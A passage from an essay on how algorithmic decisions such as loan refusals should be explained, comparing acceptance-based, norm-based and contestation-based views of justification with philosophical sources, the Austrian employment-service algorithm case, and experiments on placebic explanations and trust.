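In Henin and Le Métayer's example of the debt cap, the applicant can argue that the cap isn't a valid rule, for instance because it conflicts with a higher rule such as a law against discrimination, or that the bank applied it wrongly, say by counting a debt she has already paid off. If she can do neither, her disagreement makes no difference. Henin and Le Métayer built this idea into Algocate, a framework in which people can challenge an algorithm's results and the answer has to refer to a norm.

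In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu reach a similar view through the philosophy of action. Motivating reasons move someone to act, while normative reasons count in favour of acting. For example, John gives blood because he suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and the transfusion service will test his blood. This motivating reason explains what he did, but it isn't a good reason for giving blood, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Babic and colleagues think that methods such as LIME are supposed to provide something like a model's motivating reasons, but don't. They want decision-makers to offer normative reasons instead, which don't depend on what happened inside the model.

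They compare this to an appeal in the American federal courts. Appeal judges usually accept the facts as the trial judge found them, and ask whether she made legal errors and whether her stated reasons are sound. They don't ask whether she actually ruled that way because she used to be a prosecutor. Someone reviewing the loan refusal could likewise ask whether the bank's stated reasons support it, and ignore how the model arrived at 0.9.

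The comparison helps the bank less than it seems to. Appeal judges can ignore the trial judge's motives partly because the trial judge heard both sides in public and had to apply the same law as every other judge. A bank that writes a letter after its decision has done neither. Babic and colleagues also make an exception for a judge who took a bribe, so motives sometimes matter.

### Tom's place in the queue

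In their main example, an algorithm puts a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney transplant, and he asks why. Babic and colleagues would answer him by weighing how badly he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, and how much healthy life he would gain compared with other patients. They would also rule out some considerations, such as his race or religion, whatever the consequences.

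To show that a decision can fail this test, Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 patients. Fifty are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and fifty are black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. The algorithm gives the white patients the first 50 places, and Tom, who is black, is in 57th place. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this. But a rule of treating the sickest first could produce the same queue, and they take such a rule seriously when they discuss a flu outbreak. They say the rule remains convincing if white patients are refused less often because they really are sicker.

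They also consider a lottery in which a coin decides each patient's place, where one could argue that even a very uneven result was fair. They think a random process might be acceptable for urgently distributing scarce vaccines, but not normally for organs. They don't say whether a fair process or a fair outcome matters more in general, and expect the answer to vary by field. So even in a case they chose for being extreme, whether Tom's place is justified depends on which norm applies, and Tom can dispute which one does.

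### Reasons that are good one at a time

Reasons that are each good on their own can also be bad in combination. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients, notices that most of them are white, and switches to treating the poorest. Each rule is defensible and the overall figures now look balanced, but the hospital still has to justify the switch.

A bank could do something similar without telling anyone. Suppose it refuses applicants from one part of town if their score is above 0.5, and everyone else if it is above 0.6. Either limit may be reasonable, and each refusal letter could give a good argument for its limit. The unfairness appears only when someone compares the letters. Some defenders of justification think an auditor can find such unfairness by checking the bank's stated reasons for consistency, without knowing how the model works. This is plausible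 if every letter states a precise limit, but the auditor will find no inconsistency if the letters say only that the applicant's record is "insufficient".

Defenders also disagree about who should write the reasons. Babic and colleagues doubt that machines should, because no collection of facts determines which ethical principle should take priority. Others would have a second program generate an argument for whatever the first one recommends. They hope that any argument for a wrong decision will contain a false premise or a bad inference that staff can notice. But staff may miss the flaw, just as Govier's lecture audience didn't notice the weak reply about nuclear weapons.

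### What the public is owed

An applicant who sees only their own letter can't compare it with other people's, so someone else has to make the comparison. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that those who govern by algorithm owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, but also to the people they decide about.

Lazar asks three questions about power: what someone uses it for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to use it. A decision can be correct and still fail on the second and third. The second question includes whether an agency follows rules that people can know in advance, treats like cases alike, and lets people see and answer the evidence against them. On the third, an agency's right to govern others has to come from democratic authorisation.

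Lazar's publicity requirement is that any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether those who govern her meet these standards. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people picked, and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the passer-by cannot tell whether he is entitled to give the order. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority, which makes publicity part of having authority as well as a way of checking it.

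This requirement calls for an explanation that suits a reasonably competent citizen, not an argument that works on a particular person. The explanation can often be about the system as a whole. If publishing it would let people game the system, Lazar would have the community's representatives examine it on everyone's behalf. He also thinks that if a decision was right but the process was illegitimate, the person affected often has no valid complaint, while the rest of the community clearly does. On the acceptance view, the explanation would need to convince only the person affected.

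Lazar also disagrees with those who think that good reasons for an outcome are enough. Babic and colleagues point out that people trust paracetamol although scientists don't fully understand how it works, and argue that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust for similar reasons. Discussing a similar medical example, Lazar replies that medicine has three features that are often missing elsewhere: researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get well. Lending fits this description poorly because a bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have, and its interests differ from its applicants'.

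Defending the outcome can also leave a fault in the process undiscovered. Robodebt, an automated system in Australia, sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. A class action revealed that it averaged their incomes, which Lazar says it should not have done.

The values built into a system need checking too. Reuben Binns has applied John Rawls's idea of public reason to algorithms. Public reasons are roughly those that no member of a community could reasonably reject as a basis for acting on the community's behalf. A bank that refused loans because its owners thought debt was sinful would fail this test, while one that cited the default rate among people with similar records might pass. Lazar is open to this requirement but thinks it probably matters more that the reasons are on the public record, where people can object to them.

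It is debatable whether a bank governs its applicants in Lazar's sense. He mentions credit decisions as an exercise of power but mainly has public agencies and online platforms in mind. Our applicant can try another bank, but if every lender used the same model, she would depend on it nearly as much as a citizen depends on a public agency.

### What someone needs in order to object

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the person affected by a decision. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate teachers and help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Without an explanation, they could hardly show that a rating was wrong, and the remaining teachers didn't know how to avoid a similar rating.

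Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they need to be able to stand up for their own interests, which she calls informed self-advocacy. This includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and getting mistakes or unfair treatment put right. Our applicant might want to tell the bank, before it settles its policy, that it should treat payments missed through illness differently. She might want to know how many months of regular payments she needs before she applies again. And if one of the missed payments belonged to another customer, she would want the bank to correct its records and reconsider.

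The right applies to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute goods important to justice. Vredenburgh's example is fair access to credit, which she says people need in a society based on private property. She claims only that a bank should take its customers' interests into account, not that they should have as much influence over its rules as citizens have over laws.

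Vredenburgh distinguishes explanations that give an agent's motives, those that give the causes of an action, and those that give the normative reasons for it. She defends a right to causal and normative explanations based on rules. The applicant would learn which rule the bank applied to her and the reasons that support it. This is more useful to her than Shapley values, because she can apply a rule to her circumstances next year. Vredenburgh also wants experts to explain, free of charge, how a system treats the population as a whole, so people don't have to investigate it by themselves.

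An explanation of this kind can succeed even if the applicant rejects everything in it. A lender might write, "We refuse anyone who has missed two payments in the past year, for any reason." This may make the applicant angrier than a sympathetic letter would, but she would know when to reapply and exactly which rule to challenge.

### The Austrian employment service

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, propose four principles for writing justifications:

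- Normative: describe the norms, values and intentions that guide the system, instead of its mechanics.
- Argumentative: include the views of different people with a stake in it.
- Challengeable: invite the reader to disagree.
- Relational: suit the relationship between the organisation and the person it is addressing.

They apply these principles to a system that AMS, the Austrian public employment service, developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. A 2023 judgment by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (*Ro 2021/04/0010-11*), describes how the system worked. It used ten facts about a jobseeker, including her age group, sex, education, health and caring duties, to calculate how likely she was to be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It then placed her in a group with high, medium or low chances. It didn't consider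 her motivation, debts or housing. Advisers were to use the result as a starting point for a conversation with her.

According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the service planned to give the most support to the middle group. A complete description of the calculation wouldn't tell a jobseeker in the low group why people with better chances should get more help than she does. Kolářová and Schmude drafted two information sheets to address questions that a description leaves open. One gives points for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people. A point for it might be that someone wrongly placed in the low group could miss out on expensive training, and a point against it might be that her adviser can overrule the system. The other lists the ethical principles that guided the system's development, as the institution stated them.

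The second sheet is weaker, because an institution can state principles it doesn't follow. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system meets those principles, and warn that a justification without evidence can be adjusted to satisfy readers without giving them any true information about the system. Providing a way to object is also harder than inviting objections. If a jobseeker disagreed with her adviser about her chances, the adviser had to record the disagreement. But she can't contest the result this way unless the record can lead someone to change it.

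The people who challenged the system were officials. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof records that the data protection authority banned it in August 2020, with effect from the following January, unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. Kolářová and Schmude say incorrectly that a court stopped the system that year. The authority argued that the law described the service's general tasks without authorising this kind of profiling, and that advisers might simply follow the score. On 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court, the first court to rule on the ban, found the existing law sufficient and annulled the ban. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment in December 2023. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the lower court ruled for the service again on 1 September 2025, because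 advisers kept full authority to decide.

Eurofound says this ruling supports the system's continued use. However, VOL.AT reports that the ban had already forced the service to delete everything connected with the system in the autumn of 2020, including nearly all of a development worth about 2.5 million euros. The head of the service said the system would not be revived.

The authority's main complaint was about legal authorisation, which is close to Lazar's question of who has the right to decide. Persuading every jobseeker that her group was correct would not have answered that complaint. The case also supports Kolářová and Schmude's view that institutions rather than individuals should bear the main responsibility for checking such systems, since an unemployed person could hardly have kept up a lawsuit for five years.

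### A challenge move by move

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that individuals could use to challenge a decision. The person affected enters a dialogue with a representative of the organisation, who has to show that the decision complies with norms set outside the system. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and tells him that it took his age into account. That may explain the refusal, but it doesn't justify it under anti-discrimination law. The bank would have to connect his age to its policy, for example that borrowers must be adults and must finish repaying before they retire.

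The person can challenge the data the system used, the system itself or its result. The organisation doesn't have to reveal how the model works, because Dignum and colleagues designed the procedure for systems that outsiders can observe only through their inputs and outputs. The two sides take turns making one of three kinds of argument. A supposition states a claim without giving support. An association supports a claim with premises, which are suppositions until someone questions them. A perception appeals to an observed fact, such as the date of birth on an identity card. Suppositions are generally the weakest and perceptions the strongest.

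Here is how the applicant's challenge might go if the bank's written policy excuses payments missed through illness.

| Move | Argument | Kind | The refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank: "We should refuse you." | Supposition | stands |
| 2 | Applicant: "You should not." | Supposition | falls |
| 3 | Bank: "We refuse people who have recently missed two payments, and you have." | Association | returns |
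| 4 | Applicant: "I have not." | Supposition | falls |
| 5 | Bank: "Here is your payment record." | Perception | returns |
| 6 | Applicant: "Your policy excuses payments missed through illness, and I was ill." | Association | falls |
| 7 | Bank: "You were not ill." | Supposition | returns |
| 8 | Applicant: "Here is my doctor's letter." | Perception | falls |

In moves 2, 4 and 7 the speaker only denies a claim, which amounts to asking "why?". This lets both sides leave most claims undefended until someone questions them. Move 6 defeats the bank's argument because an explicit exception is stronger than the general rule. After move 8 the bank has no stronger argument, so her appeal succeeds. If she had run out of arguments after move 5, it would have failed. Dignum and colleagues also suggest attaching obligations to each possible ending, so the bank might have to reconsider her application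 or correct her file.

Unlike the beer-guessing program in the previous section, this procedure lets the applicant submit evidence and win. But she wins only because the policy has an exception for illness. Without one, she would have to argue that the policy itself is unfair. Dignum and colleagues allow arguments based on values, but they say that the context, the institution's policy and the law determine which kinds of argument count. They add that people might also be able to contest the list of permitted arguments, but they don't say who would decide that dispute.

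She could also lose because she doesn't know what to say. If the policy excuses illness but nobody has told her, she would probably give up at move 5. Contestation therefore depends on the kind of explanation that Vredenburgh defends.

### Whether someone still has to be convinced

Babic and colleagues argue that agreement shouldn't be the test, because a whole population could agree that slavery is permissible and it would still be wrong. Similarly, the applicant's agreement can't make an unfair refusal fair. They also warn that organisations may use justifications to placate people and suppress criticism. A bank that needs only the applicant's agreement has a motive to do this.

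Defenders of the acceptance view can reply that norms are disputed too. Babic and colleagues concede that nobody has a "moral microscope" for seeing what is right. They define a justifiable system as one with a "sufficiently acceptable" ethical justification for its expected benefits and harms, which leaves open who has to find it acceptable. Vredenburgh likewise tests a proposed right by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it. If the bank appeals to equal treatment and the applicant appeals to individual circumstances, someone has to be convinced that one matters more, and the bank needs a reason for excluding the applicant from that discussion.

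The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the applicant is the one who must be convinced. A legislature, a regulator or a court can decide which norm takes priority, and people can later persuade it to change that decision. A rule that needed the consent of everyone it disadvantaged would rarely survive, since each would have a stake in rejecting it. The reply does support listening to the people a rule would disadvantage while it is being written. Kolářová and Schmude cite a system for distributing donated food in which the people affected could choose which values to prioritise, such as access to food or travel time. Taking part made them more willing to accept decisions that favoured someone else.

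The case for contestation rests on a different worry, that a persuasive letter can keep an error hidden. An applicant convinced by the letter won't check whether one of the missed payments belongs to another customer. If one does, she would have won a complaint, but the acceptance view would count the letter as a success because she didn't make one.

Tajouri and colleagues have a partial answer, since their communicative model lets applicants raise objections and offers a review. They could add that contestation needs persuasion too, because nobody wins a challenge without persuading a reviewer. But in a challenge the applicant also does the persuading, and the reviewer can overrule the bank. To prepare her case, she needs the facts both for and against the refusal. A bank that only wants her to agree has little reason to mention the facts against it.

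### One refusal judged in four situations

The views differ most clearly when the circumstances of the refusal change. The table uses the simplest form of the acceptance view, in which an explanation succeeds if the applicant agrees.

| Situation | Acceptance | Public norms | Contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank applies a fair rule correctly and offers an appeal, but she still disagrees | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds if she has what she needs to appeal |
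| One missed payment is another customer's, but she trusts the bank and agrees | Succeeds | Fails | Fails if the letter gives her no chance to spot the error |
| The reasons are good and she agrees, but she could not have appealed | Succeeds | Succeeds for Babic and colleagues, fails for Lazar if the bank governs her | Fails |
| The letter gives good reasons and she agrees, but the model really relied on her address | Succeeds | Can succeed for Babic and colleagues, fails for Lazar if the bank governs her | Fails for Vredenburgh |

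Even people who want the applicant to be able to object disagree about the last situation. Dignum and colleagues propose a dialogue that tests the reasons the bank puts forward, and the bank could defend those against every challenge she thinks of. Vredenburgh wants her to know the rule that produced the refusal. If the letter mentions only her missed payments, she may pay on time for a year, apply again from the same address, and be refused again.

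## Does acceptance show that a decision is legitimate?

Suppose the bank asks a thousand people whose loans it has refused whether they accept the decision, and 700 say yes. The bank has learned a lot about its perceived legitimacy, but perhaps nothing about its normative legitimacy. Acceptance is evidence that a refusal was right only if applicants who were rightly refused accept more often than those who were wrongly refused. Even if nearly everyone accepts, that is no evidence if both groups accept equally often.

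Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepts})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepts})}=\frac{P(\text{accepts}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{accepts}\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose 800 of the thousand refusals are right and 200 are wrong, so the odds that a refusal is right are 4 to 1. If 70% of each group accept, 560 of the rightly refused and 140 of the wrongly refused accept, and the odds are still 4 to 1. If only 35% of the wrongly refused accept, the numbers are 560 and 70, so the odds among those who accept rise to 8 to 1. Suppose the bank then hires a better writer, and acceptance rises to 80% among the rightly refused and 60% among the wrongly refused. The bank now gets 760 acceptances instead of 630, but each one is weaker evidence that the refusal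 was right, because the odds have dropped to 640 to 120, or about 5 to 1.

An experiment can directly test whether acceptance shows that a decision is legitimate only if it includes both right and wrong decisions, and most don't. Researchers usually ask people whether they agree with a decision, think it fair or understand it, and only some test whether people can spot a wrong one. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also separates the trust people report in questionnaires from the trust they show by going along with a system. It counts frequent agreement with wrong decisions as overtrust.

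### Justifications for expert advice

If Tajouri and colleagues are right that people accept decisions that seem justified to them, a justification should win more acceptance than a description. The classic evidence comes from expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors judge the output of a simulated auditing system. It offered three kinds of explanation: a trace of the steps leading to a conclusion, a justification giving the knowledge behind a step, and an account of the overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

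For a loan, the trace might be "two missed payments, therefore high risk". The justification would add that people who miss payments default more often, but it wouldn't include a defence of the bank's policy of refusing such people. Ye and Johnson's result therefore covers only part of what Tajouri and colleagues call justification.

Liao and van der Torre's *Explanation Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2020) still cites this small experiment in its opening lines as empirical support for using formal argumentation to explain AI, and then extends Dung's theory to record which arguments explain the acceptance of others. But Ye and Johnson measured changes of belief among professionals who were using the system, and nobody in the experiment was the subject of a decision. They expect their result to hold in fields where decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard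 to verify. Lending is such a field for applicants, who can't easily check whether the bank is right. A change of attitude is also hard to interpret in these fields, since it may be a change for the worse.

### Explanations that carry no information

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether a reason needs any content to be effective. In a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. Langer and colleagues measured only whether people complied.

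| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Big | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a big favour, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. The real reason seemed to help, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

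The blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) shows that the data give little support to the claim, common in popular accounts of this study, that any reason will do. Across both kinds of favour, 37.5% of people complied without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one. Even the large gap of 33 percentage points in the top row has a standard error of 14 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 60 points.

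Folkes (1985) tested the copying-machine request again in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*. In an experiment with 82 people, fewer complied when the reason given was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Two further experiments, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Folkes's participants at least noticed the reason and treated illness as a better excuse than impatience, as our applicant wants the bank to do.

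Langer and colleagues predicted that people would start to think when a response took effort, which is different from the decision being important. Accepting a loan refusal takes no effort, since the applicant only has to put the letter away, whereas objecting takes an evening of paperwork. On their theory, a refusal letter that gives empty reasons in a familiar format could get the same automatic response as a request for a small favour, even though a loan matters much more than a place in a queue. None of these experiments tested that.

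Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea in software. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imagined mother who dislikes salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Reported trust was similar with real and empty explanations and mostly lower with none. Four people in each group that got explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

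With groups this small, a split of none against four would turn up by chance about 9% of the time. The empty explanations also contained a promise that the group without explanations never saw. The app told users that they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise rather than to the word "because". Eiband and colleagues suggest that future experiments compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the content made the difference.

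People can also welcome an explanation without acting on it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who used an AI tool to plan shifts valued its explanations and spent more time looking at them, but they did not accept its recommendations significantly more often and were no more confident in their decisions. Trust was strongly correlated with how good they thought the tool's explanations were (0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The paper compares this to the effect of empty explanations, because participants seem to have taken the explanation as reassurance without examining it.

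In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people who saw bogus explanations were even less likely to follow an AI's predictions. So empty or bad reasons raise trust only sometimes, and no experiment has yet shown when.

### Different explanations for the same refusal

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied reactions to decisions more like our applicant's. Their cases included refused loans, a denied promotion and a frozen bank account, and every case ended badly for the person concerned. They tested four styles of explanation:

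- the influence of each input on the decision
- the changes that would have led to a different decision
- a similar past case
- statistics on people in the same demographic groups, such as age or gender

Participants rated whether they agreed with and understood the decision, whether the factors were appropriate, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome, but they did not have to identify wrong decisions.

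In the main online experiment, 325 people each saw 12 cases with explanations in a single style or with none. The style made little difference to most ratings. It mattered a good deal in a second experiment, where 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same person, each explaining the decision in a different style. Explanations that cited a similar past case got the worst ratings. Participants often rated the process less fair and the factors less appropriate after reading one of these than after reading what would have changed the outcome.

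This is some evidence that people prefer better reasons. One past customer's failure to repay is a weak reason to expect the same of the next, as a participant in a separate lab study of 19 people objected. But people noticed the difference mainly when they could compare explanations. An applicant with one letter from one bank has nothing to compare it with, like the 325 participants who hardly reacted to the style.

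The ratings also show why researchers should distinguish understanding from agreement. Ratings of fair process and deserved outcome had a correlation of 0.69, while understanding and deserved outcome had a correlation of only 0.36. Many people evidently understood a decision without thinking that the person deserved it. Perceived fairness is harder to separate from agreement. In early tests, people took the questions about justice to be asking whether they agreed, so Binns and colleagues added a separate question about agreement. Experiments that ask only about fairness may therefore partly measure agreement.

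In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested explanations alongside human oversight and a right to appeal. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Half read an explanation of how much each piece of information had counted and what would have got Kim the loan. Separately, half read that a bank employee checks cases in which the algorithm is unsure. A third read that Kim could not appeal, a third that Kim could object and submit new information to the same system, and a third that Kim could ask a new human reviewer to make a new decision. Everyone then rated the fairness of the information, the process and the decision-making as a whole.

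Explanations made the information seem fairer, and a right to appeal made the process seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. Perceived fairness of the process predicted overall fairness more strongly than perceived fairness of the information did (coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27). If this carries over to real applicants, a bank that wants people to think it fair would gain more from offering an appeal than from explaining its decisions better.

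The effect of the appeal is partly due to what the questions asked, though. Most of it came from one of the seven questions about the process, which essentially asked whether the decision could be corrected. Two others asked whether Kim had a voice and whether Kim could influence the outcome. The table shows the average answers on a scale from −3 to 3.

| | No appeal | Objections to the same system | New human reviewer |
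|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Even when they read that an appeal was available, people on average denied that Kim had a voice or any influence. They were right to be cautious, because nobody in the experiment appealed, and a bank that never reversed a decision could have described its procedure in the same words.

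Neither experiment compared a descriptive explanation with an argument that the refusal was right. Binns and colleagues' four styles all describe how the system reached its output or what evidence it used, and so does the account of Kim's refusal. No published experiment seems to have given some people an account of how a model scored an applicant and others a defence of the bank's policy for the same refusal. The central prediction of Tajouri and colleagues therefore rests on philosophy, on their own case study and on results like Ye and Johnson's.

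### The effect of the outcome

People may judge a decision mostly by whether they like it. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) found that people thought an algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour. A favourable decision affected their judgment more than being told that the algorithm's error rates were very biased. If that is typical, customers who get loans will call the bank's model fair even after being told how badly it treats others. The paper advises anyone who judges an algorithm's fairness by user feedback to correct for this bias towards favourable decisions.

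The finding compares the outcome with only one disclosure about bias, so it doesn't show that the outcome outweighs every reason. The studies by Binns and colleagues and by Yurrita and colleagues can't settle the matter, because all their cases were refusals or other bad news. To limit the effect of the outcome, Yurrita and colleagues also asked participants to judge Kim's loan instead of their own. Those participants lost nothing, so a real applicant would probably be harder to persuade.

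Research on human decisions, reviewed by Binns and colleagues, has found that people can be worse off because of a decision and still think it just, and that they care more about fair procedures when the result is bad. When the outcome does affect people's judgment, the effect isn't always bias. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people trusted a credit-scoring system less after it unexpectedly refused them. An applicant who has good grounds for thinking she would repay learns from the refusal that the system's assessment differs from hers, and she may have information about herself that the system lacks. Her distrust is reasonable to the extent that her grounds are good. A bank that dismissed all such distrust as resentment would be ignoring the people most likely to know about its mistakes.

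### Trust in public agencies

A public agency has a further reason to care about acceptance, because it depends on the cooperation of people who can't switch to another provider. Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht (2020) call explanations "key" to perceived legitimacy in the title of an article on AI and public decisions. Experiments on public agencies have mostly measured trust, which is close to perceived legitimacy.

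In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether people find an automated decision more trustworthy when the algorithm is open to inspection and when the agency explains the decision. He used two imagined cases, a denied visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explanation raised trust, but openness to inspection did not. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one repeat of the experiment, by Fang and colleagues (2025), in which both raised trust.

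Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, ran two experiments on recommendations that police software makes to citizens. The second, with 1,005 people, tested whether it helps to tell people exactly what they could do to get the result they want. An early summary, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), calls the effect limited but real. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues conclude that explanations in any form strengthen trust, including trust people show in their behaviour, and suggest that citizens may be responding to the visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation is like.

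That would help an agency that wants trust, but it would make trust weaker evidence that the agency's decisions are legitimate. Citizens would not be foolish to respond this way. If explaining decisions is difficult and embarrassing for an agency that makes bad ones, willingness to explain is a sign of good faith. But the sign loses its value once agencies can use software to write a courteous explanation for any decision with almost no effort, because careless agencies can then send them too.

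### Good and bad decisions

In some experiments, people did respond to what an explanation contained. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of empirical research, describes a 2019 finding that explanations of an algorithm's results lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that the results were uneven, and raised it when they helped people see that the results were equal. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied how accurate a classifier was and how truthfully its explanations represented it. Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and nonsensical explanations could reduce trust. Truthful explanations did not lead people to trust a bad classifier. As in the nurse-scheduling study, the trust people reported didn't match the trust they showed.

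Hunsicker and colleagues come closest to the comparison that Bayes' rule requires. They asked 218 people to rate how suitable six job applicants were, using the applicants' CVs and an AI system's scores. The scores were accurate for three applicants. For the other three, the system rated the applicant 40% less suitable than she really was. Half the participants also got explanations of the scores. The researchers measured how far each participant's rating departed from the system's, so the study shows whether people resist a wrong score as well as whether they say they trust it.

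People departed further from the wrong scores than from the accurate ones, so their agreement was some evidence that the system was right. Explanations weakened that evidence. They had little effect when the score was accurate, but when it was wrong, people who had read an explanation stayed closer to it. In terms of the earlier example, explanations made people who were wrongly refused more likely to accept the decision, with little change among those rightly refused. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting explanations to help people notice when the score didn't match the CV.

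These results are consistent with each other if people are good at noticing faults that an explanation reveals but poor at noticing faults it leaves out. Readers can object to a nonsensical explanation or to visibly unequal results, but a sensible explanation of a wrong score gives them a reason to think the score is right. Most ways a bank might wrongly refuse an applicant, such as attributing another customer's missed payments to her, would still produce a sensible refusal letter.

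Hunsicker's participants were judging other people, so we can draw only limited conclusions about our applicant from the experiment. She might catch a false record that they would miss, because she knows more about herself than anyone can learn from a CV. But she also knows less than they did about how other applicants fared, and she has a stake in finding fault. The experiment also covers only one kind of error, inaccurate scores. Researchers can make a score inaccurate on purpose and check who notices, but they can't run the same test on whether a bank should excuse payments missed through illness, because there is no agreed answer to compare people's reactions with. Even if people could detect every inaccurate score, we still wouldn't know whether they can recognise an unjust policy.

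### What people ask to know

Experiments on acceptance usually let the researcher choose the explanation. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) instead let 24 interviewees ask a researcher whatever they liked during two 15-minute periods. They recruited the participants at a job agency and at an apartment complex where most residents were retirees. Each participant had to decide whether an institution should adopt an AI system, either one that predicts jobseekers' chances of employment or a health wristband for older people.

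People who thought a system was risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. This supports the view that describing the model doesn't answer the main question of someone who feels threatened by it. Our applicant, who has already lost something, would presumably ask why the bank uses such a system and what the bank wants to achieve. But the answer need not persuade her, so the finding equally supports the view that the bank owes her its public reasons or the means to object.

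After getting the answers, participants felt more confident in their decisions, but their understanding had gaps. Some couldn't find the information they needed or couldn't tell how much they had understood, and some tried to leave the understanding to others. Feeling well informed is therefore poor evidence of being well informed. An earlier study, *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* by Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), tested understanding more directly. Thirty people learned about the Austrian employment service's system through text, conversation or an interactive display, then explained it in their own words. All of them could discuss whether it was fair, but those who understood it better gave more detailed and better argued views. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone accepted the system's decisions, and they didn't try to steer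 people towards a verdict.

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked what people need in order to object to an algorithmic decision. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, and had them imagine that software designed for the city of Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday rentals. The interviewees wanted information that would help them make sense of the decision and put things right. They also wanted to talk it over with officials and outside advisers, get support from others in the same position, and know who was responsible for what. A letter, however persuasive, can supply only the information.

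### Acceptance after a challenge

Defenders of the acceptance view can reply that most of these experiments test the wrong kind of acceptance. Participants read one message and filled in a questionnaire. In Tajouri and colleagues' communicative model, the applicant can raise any objection she still has, and she won't accept if the bank has no answer. Her agreement at the end of such an exchange should be much better evidence of legitimacy than a questionnaire response.

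This is plausible, and by Bayes' rule it holds only if a challenge reduces acceptance more among applicants who were wrongly refused than among those who were rightly refused. A challenge could do this by revealing facts that the first letter omitted, such as the dates of the missed payments, which would let an applicant see that one of them isn't hers.

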